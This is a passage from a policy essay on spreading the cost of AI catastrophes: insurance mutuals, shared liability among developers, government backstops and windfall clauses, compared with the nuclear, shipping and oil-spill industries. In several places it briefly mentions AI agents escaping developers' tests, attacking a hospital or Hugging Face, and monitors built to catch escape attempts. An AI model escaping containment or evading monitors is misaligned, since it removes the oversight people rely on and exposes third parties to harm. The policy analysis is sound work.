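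Twelve clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share claims above $10 million among themselves and buy reinsurance together for claims of up to $3.1 billion. They have also agreed to contribute to any larger claim of up to about $9 billion. Shipowners sit on the boards, but professional managers assess the risks. An owner who neglects safety or crew training may have to pay more or lose cover. Afroze thinks the clubs have made shipping substantially safer, though better navigation and international rules must have helped too.

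According to Oxford Law Blogs, many of the largest US law firms also insure each other, even though they compete for clients and could buy commercial cover. They accept that a rival's mistake may cost them money.

These cases show that competitors can share large losses for a long time. They are less informative about races, because a shipowner or law firm that takes extra time to be careful does not fall permanently behind, and a rival that moves slightly faster does not take over the industry. Both industries also have far more firms than an AI mutual would have members, and enough ordinary accidents to learn from.

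### Forcing the developers' hand

Developers already have an industry body for safety, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. A law could push them further. The table fills in the details of the narrow law that Trout favours and the broad one that Trout rejects:

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
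| For what | Many kinds of harm, often small ones | Named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon |
| How much | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may leave out catastrophes | Insurers must cover the named catastrophes |
| From whom | Almost any insurer, including a captive | A financially strong insurer, but not a captive |

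Under the broad law, Trout expects several insurers to compete for customers, perhaps charging too little at first to collect data. The largest developers would use their own captive insurers. Even if the law required insurers to cover catastrophes, nobody would have much reason to create an organisation to study them. One insider told Trout that the work might land on somebody's "already crowded desk".

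The narrow law would cause a different problem, because it requires cover that nobody sells. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. Most would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Even if they offered $2 billion at the same rates, each developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year.

Trout wants to use this gap to make the developers act. The government would encourage them to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies form a pool if the developers didn't. The pool would charge developers more than a mutual would, give them less say in how it treated them, and pass any surplus to the insurers. Trout considers the pool a good second choice, since it too would be a single organisation with a lot of money at stake, and its only job would be to study these risks.

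The law could require either body to look regularly for new threats, since insurers are worst at pricing risks they haven't thought of. This would be easier for a mutual because its members could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies do.

The threat works only if developers believe it. A government that required insurance before any was available would have to stop the developers from working or let them break the law. Trout does not want AI development to halt for lack of insurance, and many politicians would want it even less, so developers could stall and expect the government to postpone the deadline. The pool would have to be nearly ready before the law took effect.

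The idea gained more attention after the Hugging Face attack. In September, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist argued in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that frontier developers should put their own money into a mutual. The mutual would enforce standards, have members review each other's accidents and pool safety research. They prefer this to relying on the courts, where most cases end in settlements rather than investigations by experts.

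A review by members could have spread the lesson of the valve that stuck in 1977. But members might keep the results to themselves, as reactor owners tried to do after Three Mile Island, so a good plan would also include rules on what to make public. The three authors' company, which sells AI insurance, has a commercial interest in the plan, since a new insurer for frontier developers would need standards and audits like those the company produces.

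*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes that frontier developers buy private insurance, that the industry run a pool for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and that the federal government reinsure the most extreme losses. The pool would receive enough claims to learn from, but developers would have less reason to inspect each other for catastrophic risks because the government would pay for most of the damage.

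Afroze would set up separate mutuals for finance, healthcare and human resources, and require sellers and users of AI to join if they are large enough. For example, an employer would have to join if it used AI for more than 10,000 hiring or promotion decisions a year. Victims would claim from the mutual without proving fault, and the mutual would then recover the money from any member that had broken the mutual's rules. This design could work well for everyday harm, and it would have many more members than Trout's mutual. But it would do little about a race between five developers, since most members would be the developers' customers.

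### Few members with a lot in common

Suppose each of five members has a 1% chance per year of an accident that costs the mutual $2 billion. A fair premium would be $20 million a year each, or $100 million in total. Paying for one accident would take twenty years of premiums, so the members would have to put in more money at the start. If each put in $400 million, the mutual could pay one claim in full and would then have to ask them for more.

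The largest developers can afford this. For Anthropic, $400 million is about 0.3% of the $131 billion it had in October. But they could also pay the $2 billion themselves. Trout concedes that pooling does not spread such rare and severe risks very effectively, but argues that insurance is useful because an insurer with a lot to lose will work hard to prevent accidents.

A developer that halved its risk would save $10 million a year in premiums, too little to stop it from rushing to win $100 billion. An insurer that could refuse cover might stop it, if the developer needed cover to operate, because refusal would put the whole $100 billion at risk. A mutual for AI would therefore depend even more than NEIL does on its inspections and its right to refuse cover.

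Members might also have accidents at the same time. If their risks are unrelated, two or more of the five will claim in the same year only about once in 1,000 years. But if half of each member's risk comes from something that would affect all of them, such as a trick that defeats everyone's safeguards, all five will claim together about once in 200 years. The insurer would then owe them $10 billion, and no unharmed member would be left to help pay. Their shares would probably be falling too, which would make it harder to raise money.

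The mutual could add to this danger by requiring every member to monitor its agents with the same tool, since one flaw in the tool would expose them all. It could reduce the risk by specifying how many escape attempts a monitor must catch and letting each member decide how to catch them. Shared weaknesses also make warnings more valuable, since a developer that finds one can save the other four from the same accident.

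### Secrets, prices and votes

An inspector who checks how a developer contains its agents may also learn how it trains them. Engineers borrowed from other members would be useful inspectors, but someone from Google who spent six months inspecting Anthropic could take that knowledge back to Google. The mutual could instead employ permanent inspectors, bar them from working for a member for some years after they leave, and tell the other members only whether a developer had passed. Financial auditors already see confidential accounts and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. But the less members learn about each other, the less they can check each other's work, so the mutual would depend more on its own staff and lose part of its advantage over an ordinary insurer.

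Members might also charge themselves too little. Suppose they agree to treat the 1% risk as 0.25%, which cuts each premium from $20 million to $5 million. A developer that halves its true risk then saves $2.5 million a year instead of $10 million.

Weil argues in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers judge risks more honestly than certifiers hired by developers, because insurers lose money when they are wrong. The members of a mutual also lose money, but only up to the policy limit, as with any insurer. Trout would require the insurer to have a high rating from an agency that examines insurers' finances. A reinsurer that paid part of the claims would be another useful check, since it would gain nothing from understating the members' risks.

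The most serious worry is that some members could use the mutual against others. No single developer would control the board, but two or three might. If votes depended on premiums, the largest developers could insist on audits that cost $50 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford but a start-up could not. If each developer had one vote, three trailing developers could vote to hold back the leader. The temptation would be strong, since in the two-firm game, when the mutual refuses to insure one firm, the other's expected payoff doubles from 46 to 92, whether or not the refused firm was careless.

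A partial remedy, borrowed from the shipping clubs, is for members to set general policy while professional managers judge individual cases. A developer the mutual refuses would also need someone outside it to appeal to, most obviously a public regulator. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight. INPO's experience with Peach Bottom supports the same conclusion.

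The Trump administration has considered something between the two. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering an independent regulator with industry input, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Such a regulator could hear appeals from developers that the mutual had refused to insure, and could stop careless developers from releasing their models without insurance.

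## Shared liability and common funds

A mutual works only if developers set one up or the law pushes them into it. Governments can also spread the cost of a disaster across the industry more directly. Suppose a bakery burns down a row of shops and can pay for only half the damage. The law could make the town's other bakeries pay the rest. It could send every bakery an equal bill, including the one that caused the fire. A penny tax on each loaf could have built up a fund beforehand, or the town council could pay. Each of these has a counterpart in proposals for AI:

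| Arrangement | Who pays | When they pay | Whether careless firms pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | The other firms in the industry | After a disaster, once the responsible firm has run out of money | Partly, if riskier firms owe a larger share |
| Retrospective premium | Every member of a pool | After a disaster, once ordinary insurance has run out | Usually not |
| Fund built from a flat levy | Everyone who sells the product, and indirectly their customers | Before any disaster | No |
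| Government backstop | Taxpayers | After a disaster, above what private parties must pay | Only if the government charges a fee based on risk |

### Making rivals pay what the responsible firm cannot

Friedman's 2025 proposal for shared residual liability borrows from the way American states protect insurance customers. When an insurer goes bankrupt, a state guaranty association pays its customers' claims up to a limit, mostly with money collected from other insurers in the state.

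Friedman proposes the same for frontier developers. If one of them caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest. Existing law would still determine whether the first developer was liable, and any catastrophe insurance it had bought would pay before its rivals did.

The rivals would split the remaining bill according to how risky they are. Friedman suggests estimating each rival's risk with a formula based on factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects Americans' bank deposits, uses formulas to charge banks in a similar way. Suppose a developer causes $300 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion. If its four rivals have risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they would owe $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion.

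If the developer with a score of 2 doubled its computing power and its score rose to 4, its share would go up from $40 billion to about $67 billion, so it has some reason to grow more slowly. But if it halved the chance of its agents escaping, it would still owe $40 billion, because none of the formula's inputs measures care. A regulator could add audit results to the formula, but would then have to judge each developer's safety work, which insurers already find difficult.

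Even the smallest share in this example might also bankrupt a careful company. Trout doubted that most AI start-ups could survive a sudden bill for $20 billion. State guaranty associations usually limit what they can charge an insurer in one year, and a version for AI would probably need a limit too. Victims of the worst disasters would then still not be paid in full.

Under Friedman's simplest trigger, exhaustion, rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has spent everything it has. Friedman worries that this could bankrupt a developer that is close to a breakthrough in safety, or let a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor pick up its staff and technology. Rivals could instead start paying once the damages exceed a fixed sum or a percentage of what the responsible developer can afford, or when an official decides that they should. To keep that developer careful, the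 law could make it repay the rivals' money as a loan and bar it from government grants.

### What sharing the bill does to a race

In the two-firm game, suppose a disaster costs 400 and each firm can pay at most 200. Under Friedman's rule, the winner pays the first 200 and its rival pays the rest. The payoffs are the same as in a mutual that splits every loss equally.

| Who pays for a disaster | Both careful | Only one fast: the fast firm | Only one fast: the careful firm | Both fast |
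|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner, up to 200 | 48 | 57 | 24 | 38 |
| The winner up to 200, then its rival | 46 | 56 | 6 | 26 |

The rule gives both firms more reason to hurry. A firm's gain from hurrying rises from 9 to 10 if its rival is careful, and from 14 to 20 if its rival is fast. This is because the loser, who previously couldn't face a bill, can now face one as large as the winner's, which makes winning relatively more attractive.

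The rule does give each firm a much larger stake in what the other does. A careful firm now loses 40 if its rival starts to hurry, compared with 24 without the rule. An agreement to move from a race to mutual care is also worth 20 to each firm instead of 10, so the firms would be willing to pay 15 each for inspections, which would not have been worthwhile before.

Friedman uses this to answer the worry about moral hazard. He points out that developers already take risks at someone else's expense, because the public bears the cost of any harm they can't pay for. His rule moves that cost to their rivals, who are better placed to reduce the risk. The more reckless they expect a developer to become, the more reason they have to stop it. Friedman imagines them agreeing on safety practices, hiring outside auditors and sharing tools for controlling AI systems, with an exemption from antitrust law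 (the law against companies colluding) if they need one.

The first part of the reply is right, at least if sharing starts only once the responsible developer's assets are exhausted, because a developer that would have gone bankrupt anyway loses as much as before. Sharing does more damage if it starts earlier. If the winner had to pay only the first 100 and its rival paid as much of the rest as it could, a lone fast firm's expected payoff would be 65 instead of 56.

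The second part depends on whether the firms can catch and punish each other. Hurrying alone gains a firm 10, so a fine of just over 10 would deter it if its rival always found out. If the rival found out half the time, the fine would have to exceed 20. Without fines, the firms could threaten to start racing again. Suppose they compete over successive generations of models, and a firm caught hurrying faces a fast rival from then on. Mutual care is then stable if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. Without Friedman's rule, the chance would have to be at least 47%. Shared liability therefore makes the threat more effective, but the threat doesn't work in the final round, because there is no later round in which to carry it out.

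Real developers would find it harder to catch each other running dangerous experiments. They already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, but according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), very few details of how they do so are public. Each developer might also leave the inspecting to the others, because a developer that discovers a rival's dangerous experiment saves everybody money but pays for the investigation alone.

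Some AI developers can punish a careless company. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power to smaller developers, and could refuse to supply one that wouldn't accept an inspection. Friedman's rule would give them a financial reason to do this, since the richest companies would pay for harm caused by start-ups that have little to lose. They could also use this leverage to squeeze a competitor, so a regulator would have to oversee how they use it.

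### How reactor owners share the cost of an accident

The Price-Anderson Act has made American reactor owners share the cost of very large accidents since 1975. Congress passed the original law in 1957 because companies would not build reactors without a limit on what they might owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the money is arranged in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | How much |
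|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | The first $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to another 5%, bringing the total for all layers to about $16.3 billion |
| Anything more | Congress decides | The law names no amount and no source of money |

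The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for the first layer of nuclear insurance at about $1.5 million per site, or only 0.3% of the cover. Insurers told Trout that they might charge AI developers 6–10% for catastrophe cover.

The second layer costs reactor owners almost nothing unless there is a disaster, because the law defers their premiums until damages exceed the first layer or seem likely to. After a $6.5 billion accident, for example, insurers would pay $500 million and owners would owe about $63 million per reactor. Owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the payments would take about two and a half years. After the worst accident the law provides for, they would take more than six years, a long wait for victims.

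In return for the limit, reactor owners accept all liability for harm to the public, even if a supplier made the faulty part, so victims don't have to work out which company to sue. After a severe release of radiation, owners also give up most of their legal defences. At Three Mile Island, insurers were ready to help by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced money for living expenses and asked families to return what they didn't spend, which some did. The last lawsuits ended in 2003. The total cost was well within the first layer of coverage, and no accident has ever used the second layer.

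The limit also means that reactor owners wouldn't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, has exceeded $90 billion. For a similar accident in the United States, the industry would owe at most $47.8 billion. Critics call the difference a subsidy, while supporters reply that victims are better off with a guaranteed $16 billion than with a lawsuit against a bankrupt power company.

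This record doesn't give Friedman much support. As the previous section explained, reactor owners had been sharing large losses for four years before Three Mile Island, but they began inspecting each other seriously only after the accident. This is not surprising, because the law spreads the cost so thinly. If one reactor's annual chance of a worst-case accident rose by one in 10,000, the expected premium for each of the others would rise by about $16,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for an inspector. Friedman's rule would concentrate the cost on far fewer companies. If a developer's annual chance of leaving $200 billion unpaid rose by the same amount, four rivals with equal shares would each expect to pay another $5 million a year. That would pay for several inspectors, but it is still small compared with the value of winning the race.

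Nuclear law also shows how awkward it can be to decide who must contribute. Reactors below 100 megawatts are exempt from retrospective premiums. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. It would owe nothing after an accident elsewhere, while a single reactor of the same total size would owe a full share. A rule that covered only developers who use more than a certain amount of computing power would have the same weakness, and Friedman makes a similar complaint about safety regulations that depend on a model's size.

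### Adapting the nuclear rules to AI

Trout's first 2024 proposal would apply much of this to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the cost of the damage, the type of failure, the use of biological or other weapons of mass destruction, or harm to critical infrastructure. Liability for them would have three features:

- It would be strict rather than based on negligence.
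- It would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer and not from other companies that had used or adapted its model.
- It would have a limit, set well above what developers could afford on their own, and they would have to buy insurance.

The nuclear law makes the reactor's operator liable, whereas Trout would make the AI system's developer liable. Trout reasons that the developer can usually prevent accidents at the lowest cost, especially as AI systems become more autonomous and users understand them less. This is convincing when an agent escapes from a developer's own test, but less so when a hospital removes a model's safeguards, because the hospital would pay little for the harm it caused unless the developer could recover the money from it.

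Trout defends the limit partly by arguing that no company can pay more than it has. Trout expects that raising the limit above about $200 billion would make companies do less of the dangerous activity, but not do it more carefully. In a race, though, doing less may be what the public needs. Another problem is that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, by Trout's later estimate, which would leave the developer or somebody else to pay up to $180 billion.

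Trout's other 2024 paper proposes that the government promise to cover disasters too large for any insurer, and charge each developer a fee in advance based on its risk. If a developer had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in uninsured damage, a fair fee would be $1 billion a year. Halving that risk would save the developer $500 million a year, a hundred times what it might save on the $100 million catastrophe bond described earlier.

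Nobody has data from which to calculate such a fee, so Trout would survey experts, including people who work for the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. If the experts predict on average that 20% of them will call a system very dangerous, but 30% do, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus because it was more common than predicted. People tend to think their own opinion is more widespread than others think it is, so in theory an expert who expects the others to be honest earns the most by being honest too.

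Honest experts can still be wrong, and the bonus may be too small to matter. A developer's employee who could help cut its fee by $500 million has a strong reason to play down the danger, and several employees could agree on what to say. The government could leave employees out of the calculation, but they may know the most about the risk.

Trout would return the fees to the industry for safety research, using a formula that favours projects with wide support. A project's total funding would be the sum of the square roots of its contributions, squared. If five developers each give $1 million to research on containing agents, the project gets $25 million, of which the fund adds $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million to a project with no other backers, the fund adds nothing. This directs money towards research that helps everyone, which individual developers tend to neglect. However,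 developers could also get the subsidy for their own preferred projects by agreeing to support each other's.

Trout prefers this scheme to Weil's punitive damages because it would need fewer lawsuits and make it clearer to developers which risks to reduce. It would also charge developers for dangers that never produce a smaller accident first. Both schemes depend on someone estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Under Trout's scheme, the estimates would at least come before the developer decides what to do, and the same experts could assess every company.

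### A few cents on every barrel

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is a large American fund that the oil industry pays into before spills happen. Congress created it in 1986, and a tax of 5 cents a barrel took effect in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The tax later rose to 9 cents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the fund's balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024.

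The fund lets the Coast Guard start cleaning up an oil spill while responsibility is still in dispute. The government then tries to recover the cost from the company that caused the spill.

The tax does nothing to prevent spills. At 9 cents a barrel, a tanker carrying two million barrels would bring in $180,000, regardless of its condition or how well it was run. Companies are careful because they might have to repay the fund and pay fines and other damages. In the two-firm game, if nobody paid for harm, a levy of 5 on whichever firm wins would cut the gain from hurrying alone only slightly, from 25 to 23.75.

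*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) tried to avoid this problem by proposing that AI companies in each sector pay into a fund according to how risky they are, with no public money. It considered it very unlikely that a shock would be big enough to empty the funds. That assumption seems much less safe for frontier models than it did for the AI of 2019.

The oil fund couldn't pay for the largest disasters either. It can spend at most $1.5 billion on one spill, while BP and the other companies responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill paid about $67 billion. The public was fortunate that a company as rich as BP was involved. A fund for AI would have the same problem. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $163 million, which is enough to investigate an escaped agent and repair some computers, but not to cover the damage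 from a pandemic.

Levies are also easy to let lapse. Congress allowed the oil tax to expire at the end of 1994 and didn't bring it back until 2006. It lapsed again for all of 2019, and the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirms that it expired again on December 31, 2025. The oil fund can still earn interest and collect from polluters, but a new AI fund would have no savings to fall back on if Congress let its levy lapse.

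### What tanker owners did while treaties were slow

The closest precedent for developers acting before governments do comes from the oil tanker industry. In March 1967 the supertanker Torrey Canyon hit rocks off Cornwall and spilled its whole cargo onto English and French coasts. The law was unclear about who had to pay, and claimants faced years in court.

Seven major oil companies drew up a private agreement, the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP). ITOPF's *Celebrating 50 years* (2018), a history by the organisation that ran the agreement, explains that each tanker owner promised to clean up its own spills or repay governments for doing so, up to a limit based on the ship's size. Nobody had to prove that the owner was at fault. Most owners insured the promise through their protection and indemnity clubs, the shipping mutuals described earlier.

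The agreement came into full effect in October 1969, when owners of half the world's tanker tonnage had joined. Six months later it covered 80%. By 1977 it covered 98% of the tanker fleet outside the communist countries, according to *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977).

In 1971 oil companies added a second layer, CRISTAL, which cargo owners paid for. Under the mid-1990s version of Cristal Limited's *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution*, the owner of a 100,000-ton tanker had to pay roughly the first $60 million of a spill, and CRISTAL could raise the total to roughly $135 million. Each oil company's share of CRISTAL's bill equaled its share of the oil that members received, regardless of the quality of the ships it hired.

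Governments agreed on treaties for the same purpose in 1969 and 1971, but these didn't come into force until 1975 and 1978, and many countries took much longer to join. The private schemes provided cover in the meantime, and their members raised the limits in 1987. The schemes ended in February 1997, after improved treaties had taken effect. Even so, Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching the World Hole appears in tanker spill cover* (1997) quotes an insurer's warning that nobody was sure what would happen next.

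TOVALOP shows that competitors can set up a compensation scheme in about two years, and that such a scheme needn't stop governments from acting. The oil companies created it partly to discourage coastal countries from passing their own laws. The founders had unusual influence because they owned much of the oil and ran a significant part of the world's tanker fleet. Some ports also required a certificate from the scheme before a tanker could enter.

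The schemes are much better evidence on compensation than on safety. Medium and large tanker spills fell from about 79 a year in the 1970s to 36 in the 1990s, but they kept falling after the schemes ended, to about seven a year in the 2010s. Better ships and international safety rules are more likely explanations than a scheme that charged careful and careless owners alike.

Developers could copy the promise fairly easily by agreeing in a contract to compensate anyone harmed by an agent that escapes from a test, up to some limit and without proof of fault. CRISTAL covered proven economic losses even if the victim's property was undamaged. American courts are reluctant to make a careless stranger pay for such losses. A similar clause would have let Hugging Face claim for its staff's time after the July attack. The cost to OpenAI would have been small, and the promise would have given it a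 somewhat stronger reason to contain its agents.

### When the government pays the rest

Stetler's three-layer plan, described in the previous section, relies on federal reinsurance for the most extreme losses. To take part, developers would have to meet criteria that the government could revise as AI changed. Stetler sees this as a way to keep insurers in the market without rigid regulation or a licensing system that tries to predict which models will be dangerous.

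A backstop helps victims, and insurers are more willing to sell cover when they know the most they could lose. After the September 11 attacks, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, and insurers went back to selling the cover that builders and airports needed.

A government backstop can make rich companies less careful. Suppose a developer with $131 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident. If it must cover all the damage, it expects to pay $1 billion a year. If the government pays for everything above $20 billion, it expects to pay $200 million. In the two-firm game, if the firms could have paid all 400 but the government covers everything above 100, a lone fast firm expects 66 and two careful firms expect 49 each, so the backstop restarts a race that liability alone might have prevented. For a developer with only $20 billion, the same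 backstop changes nothing except that victims are paid in full.

Trout's best argument for an explicit backstop with a fee is that the government may end up paying after a catastrophe whether or not it has promised to, and developers know this. In the game, a fee of 6 for careful winners and 36 for fast ones would cover the government's expected payout and restore the payoffs under full liability. But legislators would be tempted to set the fee too low, especially if they thought a higher one would help China.

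Penalties are another way to keep companies careful. The Department of Energy covers its nuclear contractors' entire liability to the public, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and employees who knowingly break the rules can face criminal charges. A similar system for AI would need a regulator with detailed safety rules, though liability was supposed to make such regulation less necessary.

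Some people doubt that the public should take on this risk. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that governments help to cover injuries from vaccines and nuclear power partly because everyone benefits from immunity and clean energy, and asks whether private AI systems deserve the same help. Some AI systems probably produce such benefits, but unless the law distinguished between them, a backstop would protect an AI companion app as readily as a model that discovers drugs. A government should at least find out what it might owe. Trout and colleagues suggest that the US Treasury's insurance office commission studies of possible AI catastrophes as part of its terrorism insurance programme.

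### Sharing the winnings

Sharing losses makes firms less careful partly because the winner still keeps all the gains. In the two-firm game, suppose the firms split the cost of every disaster equally, but the winner also gives its rival part of the prize:

| Share of the prize given to the rival | Both careful | Only one fast: the fast firm | Only one fast: the careful firm | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
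| None | 46 | 56 | 6 | 26 |
| 20% | 46 | 46 | 16 | 26 |
| 40% | 46 | 36 | 26 | 26 |
| 50% | 46 | 31 | 31 | 26 |

At 20%, a firm with a careful rival no longer gains by hurrying. Above 40%, each firm does best by being careful whatever the other does. If they share everything equally, they behave like a single company and gain nothing by racing each other. Antitrust authorities would probably object, because competitors that split their profits also have little reason to offer customers a better product or a lower price.

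A Windfall Clause avoids some of this by giving the money to good causes instead of rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely high profits. They mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI fairly, but Bova and colleagues found that such a promise could also make a race safer.

They added it to the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, or how much the teams mind losing. If the winner donates a share *τ* of the prize, and the teams consider a donation *d* times as bad as a disaster, enmity is multiplied by

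(1 − *τ*) ÷ (1 − *τd*).

In the earlier example, the leader was 0.2 ahead, enmity was 1, and there was an 80% chance of disaster. Suppose *d* is 0.4, so the teams value donated money at 60% of money they keep. If the winner donates half the prize, the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.32. If the winner donates 87%, the leader can make its system completely safe without being overtaken. Although the leader then gives most of the prize away, its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.65. The other team's rises from zero to about 0.52.

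This result depends on the teams caring about where the money goes. If *d* is 1, a donation is worth nothing to them and the clause has no effect, however much they promise. The model has no damages, so a team can lose only the prize in a disaster, and a smaller prize reduces both what it loses in a disaster and what it gains by winning.

When the winner owes damages, donating part of the prize can slow the race even if the firms place no value on the donation. In the two-firm game with full liability, donating just over 12% of the prize makes care each firm's best choice whatever its rival does. If the winner pays for only a fifth of the harm, it would have to donate about 75% just to make mutual care stable. A Windfall Clause therefore works much better alongside strong liability than as a substitute for it.

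Bova and colleagues find that developers gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that they would rarely want to leave after learning who is ahead. Making the winner keep its promise is harder, since a company with the world's most powerful technology might be able to defy a court. Promises about future profits can also change long before anyone wins. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its nonprofit, but in 2025 it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit shares instead.

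Developers would also hesitate to sign first, because a safer race would benefit rivals that had promised nothing. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. This protects the early signatories, but a single refusal would keep the contract from taking effect.

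## Whether such arrangements hold when some firms stay outside

Liability, insurance and mutuals can start without every firm taking part, unlike a Windfall Clause that takes effect only once all firms have signed. But they may not slow the participating firms if an important rival stays out.

In the two-firm game, suppose one firm must pay for all the harm it causes, while its rival is beyond the reach of the courts and always hurries. The liable firm expects 26 if it hurries too and 23 if it is careful, so it hurries. If punitive damages raised its payment to 120% of the harm, it would expect 21.2 by hurrying and 22.6 by being careful, so it would be careful. But the outsider would then win three quarters of the time, so the expected harm to the public would fall only from 48 to 38. If both firms were careful, it would fall to 8, four times the reduction.

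Gan gets a similar figure from the model with three developers. If one developer cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That fall is 27% of the reduction from a rule that binds all three.

The result depends heavily on how strong the outsider is. In this table the liable firm pays for all its harm, and the last column assumes that it makes whichever choice pays better:

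| The outsider | Liable firm's chance of winning if fast | Its chance if careful | It expects if fast | It expects if careful | Expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally capable | 50% | 25% | 26 | 23 | 48 |
| Somewhat behind | 70% | 45% | 36.4 | 41.4 | 30 |
| Far behind | 90% | 80% | 46.8 | 73.6 | 16 |

Full liability makes the firm careful as long as care takes away less than about 43% of its chance of winning. So a modest lead over the outsider may be enough to keep the firm careful, and a government that wants liability to work at home has a reason to hold foreign rivals back. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues along these lines that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But he estimates that this advantage is rarely more than six to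 twelve months.

### Foreign developers, open models and companies that insure themselves

A country may find it hard to collect damages from a company that has no assets there, but it can set conditions for doing business. Under the oil pollution treaties, a large tanker must prove that it has insurance before it enters a member country's port, even if it is registered in a country that has not joined. The United States could similarly demand proof of insurance from any developer that sells to Americans. The EU's new product liability rules instead let victims claim from the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU.

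This gives no leverage over a developer that sells only in its home country. It also does little about private experiments. AI agents that escaped from a test in Shenzhen could attack a hospital in Ohio even if their developer had never had an American customer.

Liability and insurance are even harder to apply to openly released models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone run the model and remove its safeguards. The developer can't take the model back if it turns out to be dangerous, and an insurer can't monitor what people do with it. The EU's rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects. If a criminal used a free model to write a computer virus, there might be nobody who was both liable and able to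 pay for the damage.

Gan finds one way openness could slow a race. If every developer immediately published all its discoveries about making AI more capable, nobody could get ahead, and the developers in the model would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave some research private and help foreign rivals. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the result has little bearing on the risk from criminals, who would benefit from the same publications.

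A company like Alphabet can pay for most accidents itself, so liability already affects it, but if it stays out of a mutual, it avoids the mutual's inspectors. A voluntary scheme can collapse if enough firms leave. Suppose a mutual has five members. Four have a 0.5% chance each year of a $2 billion claim, and one careless member has a 3% chance. Fair annual premiums would be $10 million for each careful member and $60 million for the careless one. If everyone pays the same, the premium is $20 million, and the careful members save money by leaving. If the mutual charges according to risk, the careless member is the most likely to leave, especially if it couldn't pay a $2 billion claim anyway and so has little to lose by going without cover.

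A voluntary scheme therefore has to offer its members something that they can't easily get outside it.

### How chemical companies regulated themselves

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept principles and codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and dealing with neighbours. But members assessed their own progress, and the association had no record of expelling those that fell short.

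King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They followed about 3,600 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the government, weighted by toxicity. They compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without meeting its standards.

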